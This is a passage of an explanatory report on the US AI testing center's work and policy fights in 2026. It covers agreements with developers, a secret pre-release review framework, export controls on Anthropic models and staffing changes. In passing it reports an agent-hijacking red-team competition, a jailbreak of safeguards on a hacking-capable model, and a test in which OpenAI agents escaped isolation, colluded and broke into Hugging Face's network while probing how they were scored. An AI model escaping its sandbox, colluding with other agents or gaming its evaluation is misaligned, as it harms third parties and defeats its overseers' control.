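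The 2026 test also shows how the center can check its work without the developer's help. NIST reported that staff ran V4 on rented cloud processors with the settings DeepSeek recommended. They then repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests, a set of difficult science questions, and got the same result. A much lower score might have meant a fault in their setup rather than in the model.

### When the center needs a developer

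The center can thoroughly test a model and publish the results without asking anyone if the model's weights are public, but not if the model is closed. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic probably made even the comparison with GPT-5 and Opus 4 easier.

A partnership also gives the center a developer that can act on its findings. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent for every customer at once because the product ran on its own servers. DeepSeek could release a safer model, but it could not change the copies that people had already downloaded. In a 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2, another open Chinese model, NIST noted that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong they are.

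### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

The flaws in ChatGPT Agent and DeepSeek's models both partly involved hijacking, and the center found the same problem across the industry. It worked with UK AISI, several frontier developers and Gray Swan, an AI security company, to analyze the results of a public competition. More than 400 people had made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

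Some models were much harder to hijack than others, and the most capable were not always the safest. Attacks that beat a well-defended model often worked on less defended ones, but the reverse was rare. A tester with little time should therefore start with attacks that have beaten the best defenses.

Gray Swan hosted the competition and supplied the data, including the attackers' strategies. The center helped design the analysis and can use the data in its own tests. This gave it ideas from hundreds of attackers, far more than its small staff could produce. NIST did not name the 13 models in its article, although a company choosing an agent would want to know which ones did badly.

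On February 17, 2026, the center launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to deal with agents more broadly. It planned to support standards written by industry, free software that lets different companies' agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a bank that receives a payment order from an agent needs to know who owns the agent and what the owner has allowed it to do. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists the agency's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation as partners.

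Anyone could contribute by answering written questions. In January the center had asked developers, companies that use agents, security researchers and others how to protect these systems. It wanted concrete examples and advice by March 9 that it could use in voluntary guidelines and its own tests. The laboratory invited comments until April 2 on a separate paper about agents' identity.

The security questions in NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* also cover the risk that a model will do harm without any attacker because it is pursuing "misaligned objectives". AI safety researchers had worried about this for years. The administration had taken "safety" out of the center's name, but some safety topics came back under the heading of security.

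The center was more selective about who joined its online listening sessions in April on obstacles to using AI in health care, finance and education. Organizations had to send in a page or less on the obstacles they faced, and NIST warned that it might not have room for everyone. It particularly wanted people who buy, test or install AI systems, according to NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption*. A hospital could explain, for example, why it had dropped a tool that did well in the vendor's demonstration.

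One critic quoted by PYMNTS described NIST's answer to AI agents as "more RFIs [requests for information], more listening sessions, more convening" and thought that agents were developing too quickly for this approach. He also doubted that the initiative would help America lead the world in AI, because he thought standards follow dominance rather than create it.

His impatience is understandable, but the center couldn't write useful guidance for hospitals without asking them what they needed. The initiative was also less than three months old when Stevie Bergman, the center's head of applied systems, discussed the adoption work at a conference in May. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* reports that she expected NIST could support organizations with pilots and evaluations, then turn the lessons into papers and guidelines. At the same event, Miranda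 Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that discussions of standards often become too technical for people from other professions to see where their work fits in.

The criticism now looks stronger. On November 24, 2026, nine months after the launch, NIST's list of the center's news had no later items named for the initiative. The center may have used the comments in other work, but the people who sent them could not tell from the list what had happened to their advice.

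## Five developers and a voluntary review before release, May to September 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could break into major operating systems and applications without human help. It held back a public release and gave the model to 50 organizations to find and repair flaws in their own software. By early June the US center had testing agreements with five developers, and President Trump had ordered a separate, voluntary review of models before release that included a classified test of hacking ability.

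### The agreements of May 5

On May 5, 2026, the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. Axios called this a "sharp change" from the White House's earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. The center's own work changed less, because it had kept testing American models under Trump. But it could now expect early access to models from most of the leading American developers.

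The basic exchange was the same as in 2024, but NIST also described three features it had not mentioned when it announced the first agreements: models with reduced safeguards, tests in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies. These evaluators may take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST wrote only that the agreements "support" such testing. The difference matters to developers because any employee who works on a classified test needs a security clearance.

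NIST described the new agreements as flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. But it does not seem to have published them, so outsiders know as little about the exact terms as they did in 2024.

The center had done more than 40 evaluations by then, or about two a month since the first agreements. It had published results for only a handful of models, several of them Chinese. NIST did not break the total down by developer or subject. The total therefore shows that testing was regular but not how thorough it was, since a quick check of a minor update and a two-month study of a new model could each count as one evaluation.

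### Meta and other developers

The New York Times reported that Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement, according to *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, a Reuters summary in The Straits Times. Four people told the New York Times that the administration was pressing Meta by email to submit its models. Meta had released its Muse Spark model in April. It told Reuters in June that it was working through the details and hoped "to sign the agreement soon".

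Herald Business reported that Ben Kass, a Commerce Department spokesperson, called the approach to Meta "standard practice". That is plausible, because recruiting developers is part of the center's job. The other companies had been sharing models for months before the administration had an official review process, according to Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*.

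Neither Meta nor the center seems to have announced a signed agreement since then. Amazon also develops models, but NIST has not announced an agreement with it, and the Times evidently did not count it as a major developer. The publicly known total is still five.

### From a May draft to a June order

White House officials were already planning a larger effort when the center announced its agreements. They had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to get new models first, but without the power to block their release.

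In late May the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order, then abruptly postponed the event, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. The main change was how long the government would have with a model. The draft allowed up to 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and the final order allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also added the Commerce secretary to the officials whom the designers must consult.

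The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes three provisions for frontier models. First, it calls for a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". Second, it calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to such models. Third, it provides for the government and the developer to jointly choose "trusted partners", who will get the model early so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

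The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing toxins but mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify under the order's text. The center's own agreements can also cover biology and chemistry.

The order allows an access period of up to 30 days before the date the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which may be earlier than the public release. Engadget instead described it as up to 30 days before a model becomes public. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer a week.

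### One model's path through the review

Suppose a company called Larkspur has trained a closed model, L5, and wants to give it to trusted partners on November 1. The numbers below are invented because the real benchmark is secret, but the steps match those in the order.

1. In September, Larkspur's own tests show that L5 is good at finding flaws in software. Larkspur asks the government whether L5 is a covered frontier model. It could also decide not to ask.
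2. Government testers give L5 the classified benchmark of 50 hacking tasks, on which the threshold is 30. L5 completes 34, so it is covered. Officials may share the assessment with Larkspur "as appropriate", which might mean the result without the tasks.
3. Larkspur gives the government access on October 2, 30 days before the planned release to partners. The two sides have agreed on rules to protect the model from theft and limit what officials may do with it.
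4. Larkspur and the government choose a bank, an electricity company and a maker of operating systems as partners. These get L5 on November 1 and use it to look for holes in their own systems.
5. Larkspur releases L5 to the public on November 22, which is 51 days after the government first got it. Larkspur chooses this date itself, because the order sets no waiting period after the partners get access.

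If L5 had completed only 26 tasks, Larkspur could have skipped the last part of the government's review and still had the center test L5 under a separate agreement. If officials found a serious problem in October, they could ask Larkspur to fix it or wait, but the order gives them no power to require either.

At a briefing in August, officials encouraged companies to share models that were close to public release instead of early versions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The government learns more about what customers will get by testing a nearly finished model, but the company has less time for repairs. If testers found a flaw in L5 on the twenty-fifth day, Larkspur would have five days to fix it before the partners got the model. By contrast, UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards for months in 2025, long enough to test several rounds of repairs.

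### A larger role for the security agencies

The order gives most of the work to agencies outside the Commerce Department. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, design the benchmark and the framework. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department (now called the Department of War), makes the most important decision, which is where to set the threshold.

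| Body | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| NSA | Designs the benchmark and framework with the Treasury and CISA, and decides the threshold |
| CISA | Designs them with the other two, advises on the threshold, and issues security directives for civilian agencies |
| Treasury | Designs them with the other two, and sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the design and on the threshold |
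| Commerce Department, through NIST's director | Advises on the design |

The Treasury's clearinghouse is meant to help companies and infrastructure operators coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which to patch first. This could prevent much duplicated work. Without coordination, if 20 companies used the same model to scan the same program, its maintainers might get 20 reports of one flaw.

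The NSA has skills that the center lacks, and its specialists had already helped the center judge o1's hacking ability in 2024. But the agency also breaks into foreign networks, and a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for that, so its interest in early access goes beyond safety. The order requires limits on the "use" of the models but leaves the details to the framework. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that in late August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" models.

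The order does not name the center. It requires consultation with NIST's director on the design of the framework, but its list of advisers on the threshold omits NIST and the Commerce Department. This is odd, because the center was supposed to be industry's main point of contact for testing. The center's position seemed to weaken further that month, when the Wall Street Journal reported a new directive affecting it and Gizmodo concluded that the White House had defanged its testing unit.

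The center still had its five agreements, its work on biological and chemical risks, and its research on how to measure AI systems. It could keep testing models that anyone can download. But a developer worried mainly about hacking now had a good reason to contact the NSA first.

The new elements were the NSA's role and a formal process involving the president's own advisers. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation" of frontier models, but that overlooks the center's work since 2025.

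### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the framework. On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework "was complete by the deadline" but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials briefed invited companies at the White House. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia were among those that had access to the details, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry.

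Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about these meetings. They told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The models would stay in high-security environments during the review, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several offices would take part.

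This definition is narrower and vaguer than the order's. The order concerns AI models in general, but the framework leaves out open models such as DeepSeek's. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them. This exemption is strange from a security point of view, because developers can't recall an open model, so a review could prevent harm from one only in the weeks before release. But Chinese developers would be unlikely to submit their models, so including open models would mostly slow down American developers. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies the framework might later cover open models.

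The framework's secrecy drew complaints from groups that rarely agree. ARI, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," according to Fortune (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. He thought it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

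Semafor also reported that companies that were not at the briefing might stay out of the review because they didn't know enough about it. Axios' sources said many developers of less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework anyway, but a small company can't be sure of that without a definition it can read. Small companies are also the least likely to have a lawyer in Washington who can find out.

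The government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret. Secrecy keeps the tasks out of training data and stops hostile states from learning which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous. Neither reason explains why the administration has to hide the procedure. It could publish how long each step takes, how officials protect a model from theft, and how a company can dispute a decision, without revealing any of the hacking tasks.

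It could also publish the rules for choosing trusted partners. A bank that gets a powerful model three weeks early can fix flaws that its competitors don't yet know they have. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear in August which organizations would qualify, or whether foreign governments could. The British government did not answer Axios' questions, and the European Union declined to comment.

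On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework. It does not seem to have done so since, although the administration told companies in August that it would hold a public event to promote the framework.

It is also unclear which models have gone through the review, and no government announcement appears to name one that has completed it. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating when he discussed the program in late August. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request in June, but the agencies had not finished designing the framework by then.

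### Pressure on Anthropic

Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause limits only what that section authorizes, although the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented it as a guarantee about the whole order. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and a third prevents companies from using the order to sue the government. A developer that thought officials had kept its model too long could not enforce the 30-day limit in court under the order alone.

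The government had already shown Anthropic that it could apply pressure in other ways. In early 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened the company's business with military contractors, and Anthropic sued. The dispute was over terms of use rather than testing, but other developers could see what might happen to a company that refused the government.

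In the spring the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organizations. It cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both those organizations and the government. No executive order covered early access at the time, so it was unclear what authority the White House had to object.

The strongest intervention came on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, when the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DW reported that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem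 narrow and complained that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

A senior official gave a different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. He blamed Anthropic's response to the problem, which he thought had damaged the government's trust in the company. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the jailbreak and the correspondence. The official's concern may have been justified, since a way around the safeguards on a powerful hacking model could do a lot of harm in a few days. But his accusation was anonymous, and a published finding would be better evidence.

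The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group of approved organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick announced that "a license is no longer required" to export the models or give foreign nationals access to them, in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The June 2 order neither created nor prevented the license requirement.

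Anthropic obtained this result only after agreeing to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. A few days earlier, Lutnick had written to Anthropic that the company was committed to working with the government on standards for assessing models' security. Anthropic promised this cooperation while its best products were switched off, so it was voluntary only in a narrow sense. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. However, Trump told Axios in June that he no longer considered Anthropic a national security threat.

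### How voluntary is the review?

Anthropic's experience shows that the government can seriously damage a developer. It doesn't show that the government has punished a company for refusing a review, because Anthropic was one of the first two developers to sign a testing agreement. That cooperation did not protect it, which makes the threat to other companies less clear and weakens one of the reasons for taking part.

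Meta's case is better evidence that a company can refuse, at least for a while. Meta released Muse Spark without an agreement, and the publicly reported response was a series of emails. The administration invited Meta to the August briefing even though the company had not announced an agreement by then. Meta's position may still have been uncomfortable, since it was the only large company on the list of holdouts and had told the press it hoped to sign.

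OpenAI's case falls in between. It limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Nobody has shown that OpenAI would have faced a penalty for refusing, but the request came in the same month that its main competitor lost access to its own models.

Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described these interventions as a "shadow AI policy", in which officials deal with each case separately and never spell out the rules. This is a stronger criticism than Thierer's, because a real licensing regime would publish its conditions and allow appeals. Under the present arrangement, a company may be free to refuse, but it can't find out in advance what would happen if it did.

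The administration argues that industry and government want much the same thing. The White House presented the order as a way to work "hand-in-hand" with companies, in contrast to what it called Biden's top-down approach, and promised not to pick winners and losers. Some evidence supports this. Companies helped get the access period cut from 90 days to 30, which would have been unlikely if the government had simply been giving orders. Sources at the leading developers also told Axios in May that they were cooperating with the White House's effort.

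Developers would also have sensible reasons to take part in the review even if the government had no way to punish them. A company can learn from the NSA that its model could help a hostile state, before that state finds out. The choice of trusted partners gives banks and utilities time to prepare. If a model later contributes to an attack, a developer that had shown it to the government will be in a better position than one that had not.

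Some critics think the arrangement is too weak. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, compared AI with aircraft and medicines, whose makers can't approve their own products. He was writing about a separate accord that Trump signed in September with six companies, which agreed to monitor themselves and bring in outside experts, but his comparison also applies to the June order. A regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft under published rules, whereas the agencies reviewing L5 could only look for another law to use against Larkspur or hope it would listen.

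## Staffing, publication and control of the US center, August to December 2026

In early August 2026, when a White House official declared the review framework complete, the US center had no permanent director. The White House had also reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The center kept testing models, but over the autumn the White House took closer control of its senior staff, according to unnamed current and former officials.

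### The vacant director's post

Chris Fall resigned as the center's director on July 20, three months after he took the post in place of Collin Burns. He had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Mitchell reported that a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the resignation to Axios, but the department gave no reason for it.

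Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gave a different account in an August letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Khanna (2026) cited public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. But he also wrote that Fall had resigned, and one of the articles he cited dates from June, when Fall was still in office. The White House may have pushed Fall out, but the letter is poor evidence for it.

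Arvind Raman, who already oversaw the center as director of NIST, became its acting director. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University. Khanna wrote in mid-August that the administration was reportedly several weeks from nominating a permanent director. In November the Associated Press found that the center still didn't have one and had lost other staff.

Raman gave the center continuity, but he also had the rest of NIST to run. A temporary director cannot easily make long-term promises to a developer or university, since a successor may have other plans. Such a director may also find it harder to resist instructions from the White House.

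### A new reporting line

On October 12 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. The Information did not name the officials. According to Reuters' summary, they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Information's source, an unnamed White House official, attributed the plan to problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department.

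An unnamed senior Commerce official also told The Information that Lutnick had, six months earlier, invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the center jointly. If that is right, the two men had a say in running the center from about April, well before the public heard of any change.

The Associated Press reported on November 8 that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The AP cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The two news reports broadly agree and seem to rest on different sources, so a shift toward the White House is likely. But it is unclear whether the three officials ever moved.

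An informal arrangement is a problem for the center's partners because they can't tell from the organization chart who will decide when a developer disagrees with a finding or a university wants to publish joint work. The chart still shows the center reporting through NIST to the Commerce secretary.

### When the center stopped publishing

In early June, Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the June 2 executive order, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The Hindustan Times also ran the article, as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center continued to test models internally. White House officials had also told it to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to the same sources.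 A White House spokesperson praised Cairncross's work and the administration's cooperation, but her published statement did not address the halt.

The center did not stop publishing everything, as the table shows.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model | The center |
| July 23, updated August 12 | Assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, another Chinese model | The center and UK AISI |
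| October 28 | DualChem, a chemistry benchmark | Scale AI, which built it with the center |
| November 24 | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with a task | The center, through NIST |

The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it wrote in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research". But the assessment of Kimi K3 does seem to be the last of a particular model. The halt was announced inside the government in June but apparently did not affect reports on Chinese models until after August 12.

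The center had earlier dropped some findings about Chinese models from its evaluations. Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna, citing press reports, complained that the center had left such results out of its latest evaluations.

The public lost less information about American models because the center had published little about them since the joint tests of 2024. It had mostly left OpenAI and Anthropic to describe what it found in their products.

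### What Congress asked

A Republican senator raised the issue of the halt in June, although the Associated Press dated Congress's questions about it to August. In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26, Budd (2026) supported a role for the NSA in testing. He asked them to let the center continue its work alongside the security agencies and to allow publication of its research "to the extent possible".

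On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross (U.S. Senate, 2026). They were mainly concerned about the unpredictable restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They asked which agencies judge a model's risks, what the center's role is, whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how a company can challenge a decision. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

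In a letter of August 13, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify blocking the reports and removing the information about the company agreements, and set a deadline of September 1.

The officials may have replied privately. In November the Associated Press mentioned Congress's questions but no answers, and the White House did not respond to the news agency's specific questions about the center. Officials had reportedly asked for silence while agencies implemented the June order, but this original reason for the halt was less convincing by November because the framework had been finished for three months.

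### Why publication matters to the partners

The Kimi K3 assessment is an example of what universities gain from publication. The center and UK AISI used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test containing 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Models try to turn each flaw into a working attack and get credit for each stage they reach. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

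The testers ran the closed American models with system-level safeguards off, which university researchers usually can't do. The test's designers could therefore hardly have obtained the published scores alone. The scores showed that the benchmark still separated the best models from the rest, and that even the best models failed about half the time at the hardest stage. If a future model succeeds every time and nobody publishes the result, researchers may spend months refining a test that has become too easy.

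Publishing a test's weaknesses is also useful, because other research groups can then fix them. The two institutes also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes cautioned that the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

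A developer needs confidentiality while it fixes a flaw, but may want public credit for safeguards that withstood a government test. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none that the US center had found. The center may have found some that the companies left out, but a customer reading the documents would reasonably conclude that UK AISI had been more useful.

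Other companies use the reports to choose models. Budd pointed out that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe software. A bank that wants to run a Chinese model on its own servers can still read the July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but it may have to test the next model itself.

Published test results let the public check both developers and officials. They can show that a developer released a model despite a serious warning, or that officials exaggerated a small problem to punish a company they disliked. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic called the problem narrow and an anonymous official called the company reckless. The center seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic switched it off, according to Transformer, so its findings might have helped outsiders judge between the two accounts.

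Some details should stay private, at least until a developer has fixed a flaw. But the Kimi K3 assessment gave scores, methods and limitations without giving readers an attack to copy, so the need for some secrecy doesn't justify withholding all assessments indefinitely.

### Partners publish instead

The most substantial test results connected with the center since August have come from a partner, Scale AI. On October 28 the company published DualChem, the first benchmark from the partnership it had announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry after Scale AI asked which area of national security to start with, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

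DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds. Scale AI's experts wrote realistic questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, whereas most earlier benchmarks in this area used openly harmful requests. Reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked the questions. The company tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half of the questions correctly. The best model answered roughly 67% correctly.

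More worryingly, the researchers did not find the pattern of refusals they had expected, in which models would refuse questions with high risk and little benefit and answer those with low risk and high benefit. Even when a model identified that an answer might be misused, it usually answered.

Scale AI keeps the questions private, so outsiders have to trust its results despite its commercial ties to developers. Scale AI's head of policy told FedScoop that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. The center has not published any such analysis.

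The center's own publication in November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is a draft about methods that is open for comment until February 22, 2027. Uplift is the extra help a person gets from a model compared with working without it. Such guidance could be useful to universities and non-profits that run their own tests, but they also need to see what happens when the center applies it to a real model.

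### Political influence and access to power

Critics told the Associated Press that closer White House control might politicize decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or lead officials to soften findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, thought the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, and worried that this would overshadow consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

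None of them produced a finding that the White House had changed. But with the assessments unpublished, an outsider would have trouble noticing one.

Supporters of the move thought that being closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They had a point about prominence, because the center had fared poorly at a distance from the White House. Officials briefed Fall on the abilities of Anthropic's models in June, but Transformer reported that the center's evaluations seemed to have had little effect on the export controls. It said the outcome depended on a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. NDTV noted that the White House left the center out of Gold Eagle, a program it launched in July to coordinate reports of software flaws, although the Commerce Department took part.

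However, moving three officials would not necessarily give the center more influence. They might be heard more often in the White House but have less contact with the remaining staff, and losing three senior people would be hard on a small office. The hoped-for increase in funding had not arrived by November, when the Associated Press still put the center's annual allocation at $10 million.

The White House could also involve the center in its decisions and let it publish. UK AISI's chief technology officer is the British prime minister's adviser on AI, and her institute still released the Kimi K3 results under its name.

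### Reviewers chosen by the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment during an internal test and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Nobody had told the models to do this. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated by arrangement with OpenAI and published the most detailed outside accounts of the incident in August.

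METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

An investigator can't reach such conclusions from a final score. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies tests of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. If testers check only whether it booked the right flight, they may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. They need a record of every step. When an incident happens inside a company, the company usually holds that record.

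The White House accord of September 29 makes company-arranged review general policy. The six companies that signed it promised to evaluate their models internally, bring in independent auditors and give their boards a role in oversight. The auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The companies also promised to work to stop their AI tools from hacking other systems in unintended ways.

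The auditors' task is narrower than a government test of dangerous abilities. A model that explains how to make a toxin may be working as intended, because its designers wanted it to be good at chemistry. The center's testers would assess how much the explanation could help an attacker.

| | Test by the center | METR and Redwood's review | Audit under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The government | OpenAI and the two non-profits, by agreement | The company |
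| Subject | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | One incident | Whether systems work as intended |
| Access | What the developer agrees to give, plus the government's classified knowledge | What OpenAI agreed to give | What the company agrees to give |
| Publication | No known duty, and few results public since June | Both published reports | No reported duty |

The center is more independent than outside evaluators in one respect, because a developer can turn it away but can't replace it with a friendlier government tester. A company can drop an outside evaluator or limit its access, as the Associated Press pointed out, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. The center's access is also voluntary, so it has some of the same weakness.

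The two non-profits did better than the government on publication in 2026. OpenAI had strong reasons to allow publication, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and the public wanted an explanation. A company has less reason to invite investigators when nobody outside it knows that anything went wrong.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing has if companies hire their own evaluators. Government testing is best suited to work that hired evaluators would struggle to do, such as comparing rival developers' unreleased models on the same test or judging a model's answers against classified information. The center could also check the evaluators. By November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies keep their promises.

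### Proposals to make testing mandatory

On the day Trump signed the June order, OpenAI made the most ambitious proposal of any developer. In a strategy paper, it called for mandatory testing by the center of the most powerful models before release, independent audits, and protection for whistleblowers. It said democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety.

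The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggested that OpenAI may also have had commercial motives. Mandatory reviews would favor large companies that can afford them, and could restrict cheap Chinese models or shut them out of the American market. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, warned that an overzealous process could slow the release of models, whichever agency ran it.

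Limiting the rule to the most powerful models would spare most small developers. The center's capacity is a harder problem, since it had completed only about 40 evaluations between its first agreements and May 2026. If every leading developer had to wait for its approval, a shortage of testers could delay a harmless product for weeks. The center would need far more staff before Congress made its tests compulsory.

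Testing was still voluntary when the Associated Press reported on the center in November, and no federal requirement seems to have followed by December.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, preferred an independent body led by the industry and modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that supervises American stockbrokers. The idea had not been put into practice. Such a body could pay testers better than the government does, but the companies it examined would have a large say in running it. It would also take over some of the center's main work, including standards and evaluations.

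### Bills to give the center a legal basis

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee advanced in June, is more modest. It would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year. According to two people who described the talks to Transformer, some lawmakers wanted to authorize much more, but a procedural rule prevented them from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Transformer strongly favors strengthening the center, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

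A firmer legal basis would help the center recruit, since few people leave a well-paid job for an office that may not last. But the bill would not require developers to hand over their models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, expected it to let the center do much the same work "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

Even the money would not be certain, because Congress would still have to provide the authorized sum in a separate bill. Transformer put the center's 2026 resources at about $15 million, counting its regular $10 million and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. An increase to $20 million would therefore add only about $5 million to the 2026 total.

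After the committee's vote, the act still had to pass the full House and the Senate. It does not seem to have become law by December.

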